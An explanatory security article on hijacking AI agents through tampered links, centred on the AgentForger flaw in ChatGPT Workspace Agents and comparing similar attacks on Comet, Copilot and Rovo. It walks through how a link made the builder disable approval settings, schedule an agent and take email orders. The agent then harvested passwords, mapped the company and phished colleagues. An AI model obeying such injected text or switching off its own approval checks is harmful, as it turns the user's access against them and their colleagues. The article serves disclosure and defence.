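# Hijacking user accounts through tampered links and persistent AI agents

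## What does it mean to hijack an account through an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and carry out several steps on a user's behalf, such as reading a mailbox, finding a file and sending a reply. Hijacking an agent means making it use its existing access to serve someone else. *AgentForger*, a 2026 report by Zenity Labs, a security firm's research team, describes a demonstration of this. An employee signed in to ChatGPT clicks a link in an email that opens a page on the real ChatGPT site. The page follows instructions in the link to build a new agent, connect it to the employee's mail and chat, and start it. From then on, the agent checks the inbox for messages from the attacker and carries out the orders in them.

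The attacker didn't steal a password, and the employee approved nothing after clicking the link. OpenAI fixed this flaw in June 2026, four days after hearing of it. But most of what the attack relied on was working as designed, and understanding why it was possible requires knowing how software gets access to act in a person's account.

### Acting without the password

A person types a password once and then uses a website for hours. Each click reaches the server as a separate request, so the site needs a way to recognise the person each time. After login, it gives the browser a session identifier, which the browser keeps in a small file called a cookie and sends back with every later request to that site. OWASP's *CRV2 SessionHandling*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, describes the session as what identifies the user on requests after login. Until the session ends,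 the site accepts the cookie in place of the password.

Access tokens do a similar job between two pieces of software. Before them, a user who wanted one service to fetch something from another had to give the first service their password for the second. The first service had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The user could shut that service out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other service using it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the replacement, using the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents permission for specific access for a set time. It may also issue a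 refresh token, which the software can use to get a new access token when the old one expires.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard with the same main title, define a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same way as any other holder. The token therefore works even if its holder is not the user.

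A connector is a link that the user has authorised between an assistant and another service, such as mail or file storage. OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps". OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Google Drive, Outlook, Gmail and SharePoint among the services that ChatGPT can retrieve information from and write back to. The user's main chance to object is before approving a connection. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested permissions at that point, and says they can disconnect the app later.

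This is why an existing connector brings up no new consent screen, which appears only when the user grants access. Afterwards the assistant presents its token, and the mail service answers if the token is valid and covers the request. The service does not check who originated the request. This spares users from authorising access to their mailbox repeatedly, but it also means that an attacker who can steer the assistant can use a consent that the user gave months ago for other purposes. That consent can even outlast a change of policy. OpenAI notes that when an organisation restricts new connections to its accounts, the restriction does not automatically disconnect existing ones.

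An agent with access to a user's account may still need permission to act. An approval setting determines whether the agent must ask the user before an action. For example, a person can connect Outlook and still require the agent to show them each message before sending it. How well this protects the user depends on who can change the setting.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The attacker's main problem is steering the assistant, and the usual method is prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, such as a shop's chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the model will later read it on another person's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,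 David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

Indirect prompt injection matters most here, because an attacker normally can't type into a stranger's assistant. A tampered link comes close to making that possible. In parameter-to-prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in a web address, and the assistant's own page passes it to the model in the place where the user's words would normally go.

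Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection, a term he coined, from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to say things its maker doesn't want it to say. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as merely an embarrassment for the model vendor. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

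A model can't be relied on to ignore instructions from strangers, because they reach it in the same input as the user's. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the task needs into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text on which a model works. The model then predicts what comes next. It may well have learned to obey text in an email less readily than text from the user, but nothing enforces that tendency.

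David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking which part of a prompt is data, training the model to rank some instructions above others, or scanning for known attacks. David C thinks it quite possible that no measure will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, holds that a solution needs new fundamental science.

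Those are judgements about how current models are built, and they don't establish how often attacks succeed. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US standards institute, reports on a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, so none was immune. This result is a poor guide to the risk from a single email, because each model would have faced about 19,000 attempts if they had been spread evenly. The share of attacks that succeeded varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not uniformly safer. The choice of model therefore makes a real difference to the risk, but an application is unsafe if its security depends on the model never following an attacker's instructions.

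### Borrowed authority

Long before language models, attackers could use someone's access to an account without stealing their credentials. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker makes a signed-in user's browser perform an action that the user did not intend. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, uses the standard example of a bank transfer. A customer logs in to a bank and, while still logged in, visits a page that the attacker controls. The page contains a hidden transfer form that names the attacker as recipient, and a script sends the form to the bank as soon as the page loads. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie, as it does when the customer sends a form, the bank's server finds a valid session and transfers the money.

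The attack works without the attacker ever seeing the cookie. According to MDN, it requires a site that changes something in response to a request, relies on cookies alone to identify the sender, and uses only request details that an attacker can predict. Sometimes one click on a link is enough, and Microsoft called the whole class the "One-Click attack", according to OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*. Zenity Labs also classifies AgentForger as CSRF, but in that case the unintended action was creating an entire agent.

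The bank's server in this story is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy described the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to that file, which the user presumably lacked, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

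Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having some authority from the company and some from the user, with no way to state which it was using when it opened a file. He also points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. The same can happen to an AI assistant. One that only summarises incoming mail poses a modest risk, but once it is connected to a tool that sends mail, any message in the inbox could cause it to send one, even though the summarising part hasn't changed.

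Willison (2025) discusses a modern version that researchers demonstrated against a tool from Atlassian, a maker of workplace software. An outsider files a support ticket with instructions buried in it. When an employee asks an assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant carries out the instructions with the employee's privileges and puts internal data into a ticket that the outsider can read. Hardy's cure for his compiler was to give it, for each file, a single object that both names the file and carries permission to write there. The compiler would then use a user's authority for the user's output and the company's for the statistics. David C doubts that any such cure will work on the model itself, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He wants designers to limit what the deputy can do and assume that it will sometimes be fooled.

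### Hijacking, takeover and plain misbehaviour

"Hijacked account" can refer to two situations that call for different responses. In an account takeover, the attacker uses a stolen password, session or token to act in the account directly, from any machine and without needing an agent. In agent hijacking, the attacker makes an agent use the access it already has. This can happen without a credential leaking, and the attacker can do only what the agent's tools and settings allow.

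NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term more narrowly, to mean indirect prompt injection through data that an agent takes in while working. AgentForger doesn't fit that definition well, because its first instruction came from a page's URL and arrived before the agent existed. The wider sense is more useful to a defender because it depends on whom the agent is working for, regardless of how the attack arrived.

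Recovering from a hijacked agent takes different steps than recovering from a stolen password. Changing the password is the usual response to a stolen one, but it doesn't remove instructions that an agent is still following. It may not disable a connector either, because connectors use a token so that the assistant doesn't need the password. Hijacking can also lead to account takeover. One of the malicious tasks in the NIST tests was to send a two-factor authentication code to an outsider, which may be all that someone who already has the password needs to get in.

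An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It may misread a request, or pursue a goal in a way that its user never wanted. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the risk from uncompromised models separately from adversarial attacks and from models with planted backdoors. The harm may look the same from outside, such as a deleted folder or a confidential file sent to the wrong person. When no attacker is involved, though, the fix is to change the agent's training, instructions or permissions. An investigator who finds a strange action in the logs should not assume either an attack or an agent's error.

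### Credentials, connectivity and persistence

Credentials, connectivity and persistence make an agent worth hijacking. Credentials, meaning the sessions and tokens behind the agent's connectors, determine what it can do and in whose name. With the right ones, it can send bad advice to the finance department from the director's address. Connectivity gives the attacker a way in and a way out, because the agent reads material that outsiders can write and can send messages or requests to places outsiders can see. Persistence gives the attacker more time, because a persistent agent is one that keeps running, or keeps state that steers it, after the interaction that started it.

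The first two overlap with what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an agent with all three is easy to trick into sending private data to an attacker. Credentials give the agent access to private data, and connectivity provides the other two. A single mail connector with permission to read and send provides all three, because a mailbox holds private correspondence, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages to anyone.

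The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it is not an exact fit here. An attacker who wants to delete files or alter a record needs credentials that allow it and a way to give the agent instructions, but doesn't need to get data out. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by removing the outgoing channel, which does not prevent such harm.

Theft can happen without persistence, which is not part of the trifecta. The Atlassian attack, for example, could succeed within a single request. Persistence lets the attacker come back. With the AgentForger schedule in place, the attacker could email new orders the following week without the employee clicking anything again. An agent's memory can serve the same purpose as a schedule. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes how researchers at the security firm Radware got ChatGPT to save malicious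 rules in its long-term memory, which continued to work in later conversations.

Repetition also helps an attacker whose instructions work only some of the time. In the NIST tests, five malicious tasks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80 per cent with 25 attempts. The model dated from October 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But repeated attempts still help wherever a model's output varies from run to run, and an agent that wakes every few minutes and reads the same inbox gives an attacker a great many attempts. Repairing the page that accepted a tampered link stops the link from creating more agents, but any it has already created will keep running until someone finds them.

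## How did one ChatGPT link create an agent that took an attacker's orders?

AgentForger attacked ChatGPT Workspace Agents by taking over the process employees use to build their own agents. OpenAI began offering the product in April 2026 to organisations that pay for ChatGPT. An employee describes a routine task, such as compiling a weekly report, and ChatGPT builds an agent to do it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), these agents run in OpenAI's cloud and can keep working on a schedule while the employee is away. In the same post, OpenAI assures customers that they decide which tools and data an agent can use, what it can do and when it needs approval. AgentForger let whoever wrote a link make those decisions instead.

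### The normal way to build an agent

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes how an employee builds an agent by typing requests to a builder on the ChatGPT site. The employee says what the agent should do or starts from a template, a ready-made outline for a common job. If given a description, the builder drafts a plan, which the employee reads and corrects before approving it. The employee then chooses the apps that the agent can use, tests it in a preview with a sample request, and selects "Create". Adding a schedule is optional.

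Zenity Labs lists five decisions in this process that should belong to the user:

- which template to start from
- what instructions to give
- which connected tools to allow
- which actions need approval
- whether the agent should go live

The approval setting matters most once the agent is running. By default, an agent must ask before any write action (sending, editing, posting or deleting something). OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (April 2026) shows that this default was in place before Zenity Labs found the flaw. The person building the agent can change the setting to "Never ask" or choose a custom rule for particular actions. This is useful when, for example, an agent has to file a report at six in the morning and nobody is awake to approve it.

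Some press accounts confuse this builder with another OpenAI product. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) describes the attacked tool as Agent Builder, a drag-and-drop canvas. Agent Builder is a separate tool for software developers, which OpenAI is winding down, according to a later update to its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products due for closure, gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date and names ChatGPT Workspace Agents as one of the products Agent Builder users can move to, so the two can't be the same.

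The mistake is understandable because Zenity, which found the flaw, calls the attacked tool "ChatGPT's Agent Builder" in its own press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* seems to make the same mistake when it dates the builder to 2025. A security team relying on these accounts might expect the November shutdown to remove the product that Zenity Labs attacked, but OpenAI is steering customers towards that product.

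### From the click to a running agent

The demonstration began with an email. According to The Decoder, which describes a screenshot of it, the subject line offered a time-saving agent template and a button led to the tampered link. The link went to the real ChatGPT site, so an employee who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong with it.

The attack worked only if the employee was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents, and had already authorised at least one connector. The second condition ruled out some organisations, because OpenAI left Workspace Agents off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. Administrators can also let people run agents but not build them, and because the link worked through the builder, the victim presumably needed permission to build. Any connector would have let the attacker create an agent with some access, but the agent that Zenity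 Labs demonstrated took its orders from Outlook, so it needed an Outlook connection.

When the employee clicked, the browser opened the builder in the employee's own session, as on any other visit to the site. The link specified a template and the first instruction to the builder. The template, "Chief of Staff", is for an agent that prepares briefings from a person's workplace apps. It suited the attacker because it came with a wide set of suggested tools. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, it produces a more powerful and flexible agent than other templates.

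Many websites let a link fill in a box on a page. This is convenient and mostly harmless if the user then has to read the text and press a button. The builder's page submitted the instruction as soon as it loaded, so the employee didn't have to do anything else. The builder then carried out the instruction as if the employee had typed it, which is known as parameter-to-prompt injection.

The builder then followed the instruction step by step. It created an agent from the template and attached connectors the employee had already authorised, including Outlook and template defaults such as Gmail, Slack and Teams. As instructed, it left out any service the employee had not connected before, so no consent screen appeared.

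Next, the builder turned off approvals. Zenity Labs describes the Outlook setting changing from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and The Decoder describes a screenshot in which every approval setting is off. The builder then published the agent, gave it schedules and immediately ran it in preview.

Zenity Labs found that previewing an agent, which OpenAI's help page recommends as a way to test it before creating it, ran the agent on the employee's real accounts with whatever approval settings it had at that moment. The builder had just changed those settings, so the first run went ahead without asking the employee anything. A preview does little harm if the agent only reads documents, but if the agent sends mail, real messages go out during the test.

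The attack was less well hidden than accounts of it tend to suggest. The instruction that Zenity Labs published contains nothing to hide the agent, although SecurityWeek calls the agent invisible and says that some of the instructions hid it. The builder's page was open in the employee's browser when the work began. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT shows users the agents they have created under "Built by me", so an employee who looked there would probably have found the new one. The attack was silent only in that it never stopped to wait for an answer. Zenity Labs doesn't report how long the build took, or whether closing the page halfway would have stopped it.

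### Orders by email

The preview gave the attacker only one run. To run the agent repeatedly, the attack used the scheduler, which starts an agent at regular intervals, such as every hour or every day. The instruction had the builder create twelve hourly schedules set five minutes apart, which together started the agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

Zenity Labs and The Decoder, which mentions the twelve schedules, both report that the agent ran every five minutes. The Hacker News reports that it ran every hour, but that is how often each schedule ran. Zenity Labs doesn't explain why it used so many schedules, but it was probably because hourly was the most frequent option. OpenAI charges for workspace agents by use, so the victim's employer would also have paid for the runs.

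On each run, the agent searched the employee's Outlook mail for messages from the attacker's address whose subject line began with a preset word. It carried out any new orders through the connected apps and emailed the results back. The attacker could send an order at any time and expect the agent to pick it up within about five minutes.

Security specialists call this command and control, the channel an attacker uses to direct software planted in someone else's system. Such software often has to contact the attacker's server, and a company's firewall may detect or block the connection. Here, the orders and results were ordinary emails to and from an employee's account. The agent ran in OpenAI's cloud, where security software on the employee's computer could not detect it.

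Defences against prompt injection try to keep an agent to its user's instructions when it reads something misleading, and OpenAI says that workspace agents have such safeguards. They would not necessarily have helped here, because the attacker had given the agent, through the builder, standing instructions to obey the emails. An agent that ignored every other command in the mailbox would still have carried out the attacker's orders.

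Zenity Labs claims that the victim has no indication of the attack. This seems too strong, because the orders arrived in a mailbox that the employee also reads. The employee might well overlook one odd message, but a long series would be harder to miss. The agent had permission to delete mail without asking, though Zenity Labs doesn't report using that permission to remove the orders.

### What the test agent did

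Zenity Labs' second report describes what the agent did after it went live. The attacker's first order was one sentence asking for a map of the organisation. The agent went through mail, chat, shared files and calendars, and sent back a summary of the company's people and their roles, chat channels, active projects and recurring meetings. It grouped the activity by strand of work, including planning for an acquisition and preparations for a board meeting. An outsider would normally need a long time to piece this together, and the summary also showed the attacker where to look next.

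Another order asked the agent to find anything important in the company's files and email. The agent searched Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook in a single run and returned three notable documents:

- a term sheet for a merger or acquisition
- a board presentation that disclosed a revenue shortfall and planned job cuts
- a company-wide list of employees with their contact details and pay

The attacker had not asked for any of these by name. An ordinary search tool needs a search term, but this agent could identify which documents an outsider would want without one. Zenity Labs considers the combination of sources more dangerous than any one connector, because the agent can search everything the employee can access as a single collection.

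The agent also searched Slack for passwords, put those it found into a table and emailed them to the attacker. The Decoder reports that one screenshot shows the username and password for a database. If they worked, the attacker could log in to the database directly, even after the agent was deleted.

In other tests, the agent wrote to people in the employee's name. It sent a group message on Teams asking colleagues to confirm their login for a new single sign-on system, with a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The colleagues would have seen a message from the employee's real account. Zenity Labs also tested phishing through Slack and a calendar invitation that included a participant the attacker controlled.

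The test involving the most money was a message requesting approval of a $242,500 wire transfer. Someone at the company would still have had to believe the message and release the money, and Zenity Labs doesn't claim that any money moved.

Two claims about the agent's effects have weaker support. Zenity's press release says the agent could collect multi-factor authentication codes and that its phishing campaigns "created additional compromised agents". The second claim would mean that AgentForger could spread from one employee to the next. Zenity Labs mentions login codes in its summary of results, but the only credential search it describes in detail was for passwords. The phishing message it shows led to a fake login page, not to another link that builds an agent. The attack probably could have spread, since the agent could send colleagues any link the attacker chose, but neither technical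 report demonstrates this.

All of these results come from Zenity's own demonstration. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in making such flaws look serious. Its reports don't include how often the agent failed or refused an order, or how many attempts each success took. The results are good evidence that an agent built this way could do these things, but they don't show how reliably it would do them in a different company.

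### Two faults in the builder

Zenity Labs traces the attack to two faults, one of which was that the page executed text from a web address. Opening a link should not change a user's account until the user confirms it, but this page made a series of changes without asking. Zenity Labs says the page had no protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), although the usual protections would not have suited a link that opens the site's own page.

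The other fault was that the same text could change security settings. An approval setting can't protect the user if the instructions it is supposed to check can also turn it off. The builder was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It had the employee's authority to change settings and used it on behalf of whoever wrote the text.

Zenity's press release mentions only one root cause, the over-permissive parameter in the link. That explains how the attacker got in, but not why one instruction could create an agent that acted without supervision.

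Zenity Labs described the chain in enough detail to work out what each repair would probably have done, but it did not test the chain with one part repaired.

| Single change | What would have stopped | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The page waits for the user to submit the instruction | Building an agent with one click | Persuade the employee to submit it |
| The builder can't turn approvals off | Sending mail and messages without asking | Have the agent read mail and files on a schedule |
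| Each new agent needs fresh consent for every connector | Using old consents without the employee noticing | Persuade the employee to consent again |
| Preview doesn't touch real accounts | The immediate first run | Wait up to five minutes for a scheduled run |
| An agent can have only one hourly schedule | Runs every five minutes | Send orders that take up to an hour to arrive |

If the page had waited for the employee to submit the text, clicking the link would not have been enough for the attack to work. Some employees would still have submitted it. The email had promised a ready-made template, so text already in the box would not have seemed strange, and few people read such text closely. Once submitted, the text would have had the same effect as before. It would also have had that effect if it had reached the builder another way, such as an employee copying a useful-looking prompt from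 a website.

If the approval settings had been protected, the link could still have created, published and scheduled an agent. The agent could probably also have read its orders and searched the company's files, because the default approval rule covers only write actions. But the agent would have needed approval to email the results, which is a write action. The first request would have appeared during the preview, soon after the click, when the employee was probably still looking at the page. An unfamiliar agent's request to email a stranger would have been the best chance to discover the attack. However, some people approve such requests out of habit, and the agent might also have sent data out through a tool that doesn't count as writing.

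Fixing the page would have prevented more attacks than protecting the settings, but protecting the settings would have limited the damage from any attack that succeeded. The changes to preview and scheduling would have helped much less, because they affect only how quickly the attacker gets results.

Some organisations may have had another safeguard. According to OpenAI's security overview, administrators can decide which of an app's actions are available across a workspace and limit the values those actions accept. An ordinary employee's session presumably could not lift these limits. If an administrator had restricted outgoing mail to the company's own domain, the agent could not have emailed its findings to an outside address, even with both faults present, though it could still have sent phishing messages to colleagues.

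### Disclosure and fix

Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. Zenity says OpenAI did this by removing the parameter that made the attack possible. Zenity made the flaw public on 23 July.

Removing the parameter fixes the page, but it doesn't by itself stop the builder from changing approval settings when instructed to. Zenity doesn't say whether OpenAI changed that as well. According to a version of OpenAI's help page from after the fix, users can still choose "Never ask" when building an agent. That is reasonable if the choice really is theirs, but OpenAI doesn't say on the page whether the builder can make it for them.

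The same page describes a safer procedure for limiting what a connector can do. When someone asks the builder for a limit, such as restricting the addresses an agent can email, the builder drafts a rule and the person reviews it before it takes effect. A request to remove a safeguard needs at least as much review.

OpenAI appears to have made no public statement about AgentForger. The Hacker News, TechRadar, SecurityWeek and The Decoder covered the flaw without quoting the company, so the account of the fix comes from Zenity. It is unclear whether OpenAI looked for agents that tampered links had created before 8 June.

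There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (2026) goes slightly further, saying there is no evidence of earlier discovery or abuse, but it gives no source, and neither of Zenity Labs' reports addresses the question. Attackers had little time to use the flaw, since OpenAI had announced Workspace Agents only 47 days before the fix. OpenAI is in the best position to check, because its servers would have received the instruction each time someone opened such a link. Customers with access to OpenAI's compliance logs could also search for unexpected agents and schedules from that period, but neither OpenAI nor any customer appears to have published results.

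## How can a link give orders to an assistant, and why do web defences miss it?

A web address can include a list of named values, called parameters, after a question mark, for the site to use in any way. Search engines have long put the search terms there, so a link can open the results for "trains to Leeds" without anyone typing the words. AI assistants can take a user's question the same way, and *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data security firm Varonis, describes a parameter for this as common across AI platforms. The parameter saves typing and lets other software open the assistant with a question ready.

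In parameter-to-prompt injection, the attacker writes the question. The attack takes six steps:

1. The attacker puts an instruction into an address on the assistant's real site and sends someone the link.
2. The person clicks, and the browser requests the page, attaching the session cookie.
3. The site returns its ordinary chat page.
4. A script on that page copies the instruction from the address into the chat box.
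5. The script submits the text without waiting for the user.
6. The assistant receives the text as the user's own message and acts on it with the user's access.

If the script only fills in the box, the text hasn't reached the model, and the user can still delete it or close the page. Automatic submission removes the only reliable check on who wrote the text, which is the user's own knowledge of whether they typed it.

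The page could at least warn that the text came from a link. But when Varonis tested Rovo, a workplace assistant, the page showed no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not label the session.

### Why the request looks genuine

The attack resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF) in that the browser does something its owner didn't intend. But a site could use all the long-standing CSRF defences correctly and still run the attacker's prompt. These defences catch requests forged by another site, and the request that submits the prompt comes from the assistant's own page.

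The most common defence is the anti-CSRF token. As MDN explains, the server puts an unpredictable value in each page it serves and accepts a change only if the request returns that value. An attacker can't guess the value, so a form forged on another site fails. A tampered link gets past this check because it opens the site's real chat page, which contains the token, and the page's own script returns the token when it submits the prompt. Some sites instead require a special header that a plain form on another site can't add, but the assistant's own script can add it.

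Another defence, a cookie setting called SameSite, limits when the browser attaches a cookie to a request that starts on a different site. Under its Lax value, the browser withholds the cookie when another site submits a form by POST, the method normally used for making changes. It still sends the cookie when someone follows a link, because a link opens a page in the main window by GET, the method meant only for fetching data. Without this exception, people would appear signed out whenever they reached a site from a link in an email.

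The Strict value has no such exception, and MDN recommends it for cookies that authorise changes, but it may not be enough either. Once a page has loaded, requests from its script count as coming from the same site, so the browser attaches even a Strict cookie to them. An assistant that loads its chat page for anybody, and only then checks who is signed in, would find the user's session and continue.

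Browsers also send servers a short description of each request, in headers that a web page's scripts can't alter. Google proposed these Fetch Metadata headers in 2019, and Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch Me If You Can*, examined what a server can learn from them. The headers record whether the request came from the same site, what kind of request it is, where the browser will use the response, and whether a user action triggered the request. If a user clicked a tampered link in webmail, the headers would describe a request from another site to open a page, triggered by a user action, just as they do for a link to a news article.

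A server can refuse requests based on these headers, but the usual rules allow links. In the analysis by Bernardo and colleagues, the policy that gives complete protection against ordinary CSRF rejects every request from other sites except attempts to open a page by GET. A stricter policy rejects those too, but this breaks every link from other sites. Even the strictest policy in the paper would let some tampered links through. When someone opens a link from a separate mail program, the browser typically marks the request as if the user had typed the address, and the policy accepts such requests.

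Bernardo and colleagues found Fetch Metadata policies on only 0.23 per cent of the million most popular websites. Wider use of the usual policies would help against other attacks but would do little about this one.

The paper also assumes that sites follow a long-standing convention that GET requests should never change anything. An assistant that submits prompts from links technically follows it, since the GET request only fetches a page and a later request submits the prompt. But opening the link still changes something for the user, which the convention was supposed to prevent.

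The same defences help more when the page only fills in the box and waits for the user to press "send". An attacker might then try clickjacking, loading the assistant in a transparent frame and lining up a harmless-looking button with the real one, so that the victim presses "send" without knowing it. But a frame isn't the main window, so the browser would withhold a Lax cookie and the assistant would treat the victim as signed out. A server can also use the headers to stop its pages from loading in a frame at all.

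### The same flaw before assistants

Ordinary web pages had a version of this problem before chat assistants did. In *JAW* (2021), Khodayari and Pellegrino call it client-side CSRF and date the first case to 2018, when it affected Facebook. The fault lies in the site's own script, rather than in the server as in traditional CSRF. The script builds a request from something an attacker can change, such as the page's address.

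Their main example is a flaw they found in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. When a page loaded, a script looked up the price of an invoice. The script read the destination for its request from the end of the page's address and attached a valid anti-CSRF token. By changing the end of the address, an attacker could make the script send that request, with its token, to a different part of the server and change something there. The link pointed to a site the victim trusted, and the server received the request from its own page.

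Khodayari and Pellegrino searched 106 web applications for scripts of this kind. They found 12,701 requests that an attacker could forge, in 87 of the applications. They built working attacks with only 203 of those requests, in seven applications.

The SuiteCRM research wasn't about AI, but an assistant that submits a prompt from its web address has the same flaw and is probably easier to exploit. In SuiteCRM, the attacker could redirect one request and had to find somewhere useful to send it. A chat box accepts any text, and the assistant will try to turn that text into searches, messages or web requests. The fix is also less obvious, because a programmer can make SuiteCRM's script check the destination against a short list of allowed ones, but nobody can list every prompt a user might legitimately want to send.

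### Three tampered links compared

In October 2025, the browser security firm LayerX described CometJacking, an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. Varonis published Reprompt in January 2026, showing a similar attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. In August, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) covered Rovo, which Atlassian builds into workplace products such as Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for shared documents.

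| | CometJacking | Reprompt | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the link could reach | The assistant's memory, and connected Gmail and Calendar accounts | Personal details and past conversations | Whatever the user could open in Jira, Confluence and connected services |
| What left the account in tests | Emails and calendar invitations | Details such as the username, and material from Copilot's memory | A private key from a Confluence page |
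| How long control lasted | One run, as far as LayerX reports | Continued after the user closed the chat | Usually one run |
| What the vendor did | Marked the report "Not Applicable" | Patched the flaw by the time Varonis published | Fixed the flaw eight months after the report |

The reach of each attack depended on the data the product already held or could open. Reprompt needed no connectors, so it could affect someone who had only ever chatted with Copilot. The data an attacker could take was mostly what that person had told Copilot. Rovo can draw on Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and more than 50 other platforms if a company connects them. The attacker also didn't need to know where the victim worked, because Atlassian supplied the user's default organisation if a link left out the organisation's identifier. One link could therefore have worked against employees of many companies.

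RovoBlast worked within Atlassian's permissions, so a junior employee's click would have exposed only what that employee could open. In many companies that is still a lot, because people rarely lose access to old projects.

It is harder to judge how much CometJacking exposed. In its summary, LayerX describes the loss of material the assistant had already handled, such as an email it had helped rewrite, but LayerX also reports that in tests the assistant copied every message in a connected mailbox. Losing a whole mailbox would be much worse, and LayerX doesn't say how many messages it extracted or how often the attack worked.

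In all three attacks, the data left in a web request to a server the attacker controlled. Comet sent the data as the content of the request. Copilot and Rovo opened an address with the data written into it, so the attacker could read it in the server's log even if no page existed at that address. The researcher loacker, who reported the Rovo flaw in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, used this method to extract the private key, a secret that lets software use another service. The report also claims success with data from Jira, SharePoint and Outlook.

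The researchers got past safeguards at both Perplexity and Microsoft that were meant to keep sensitive data from leaving. Accounts of Rovo's safeguards differ. Varonis calls its guardrails against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent" and says it usually needed no trick to get round them. According to loacker, the wording of the test prompt was chosen to get past the model's guardrails. Which account is right affects how easily an unskilled attacker could have copied the attack, but in either case Rovo was relying on its last line of defence, and nothing earlier had established that the user wanted the prompt to run.

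### Control after the chat closes

Reprompt differed from the other attacks mainly in how long it could continue. The prompt in the link had Copilot open a page on the attacker's server, and that page supplied the next instruction. Each later request from Copilot delivered an answer and brought back another instruction, so the attacker could use earlier answers to decide what to ask for next. If the first answers suggested that the victim worked in a bank, the attacker could then ask about the bank.

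An investigator who had only the link would not know what the attacker had taken, because the link didn't contain the attacker's later instructions. Varonis also found that the victim's session stayed valid and Copilot kept sending data after the user closed the tab. A user who noticed something odd and closed the page could reasonably, but wrongly, have thought the danger was over.

Varonis claims there was no limit on the amount or type of data an attacker could extract this way, but its published example has only a handful of stages, and it doesn't report how long a chain could run before it failed. Unlike AgentForger's agent, Reprompt had no schedule, so once the chain broke, the attacker needed another click.

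RovoBlast could find internal material, summarise it and send it out in one run, without a chain, because Rovo includes a research agent that can browse websites over several steps. Varonis points out that a single run gives the page fewer chances to interrupt and leaves a record that resembles ordinary research. A short attack can therefore be harder to notice than a long one, even though the attacker gets less time.

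### What the vendors did

LayerX reported CometJacking to Perplexity on 27 August 2025 and says Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact. If the tests went as LayerX describes, strangers could receive a user's email, which is a security impact by any ordinary standard. Perplexity may have seen only a feature that opens a question from a link, working as intended. LayerX doesn't mention a later fix.

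Microsoft patched the flaw in Copilot Personal, and Varonis reported that the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. By June 2026, however, Varonis had found another one-click attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot's search product for businesses. SearchLeak also began with a prompt in a web address. Varonis considers it more dangerous for organisations because the business product can access whatever its user can access at work. The assistant couldn't contact the internet itself, but data still got out through trusted services and the browser's behaviour.

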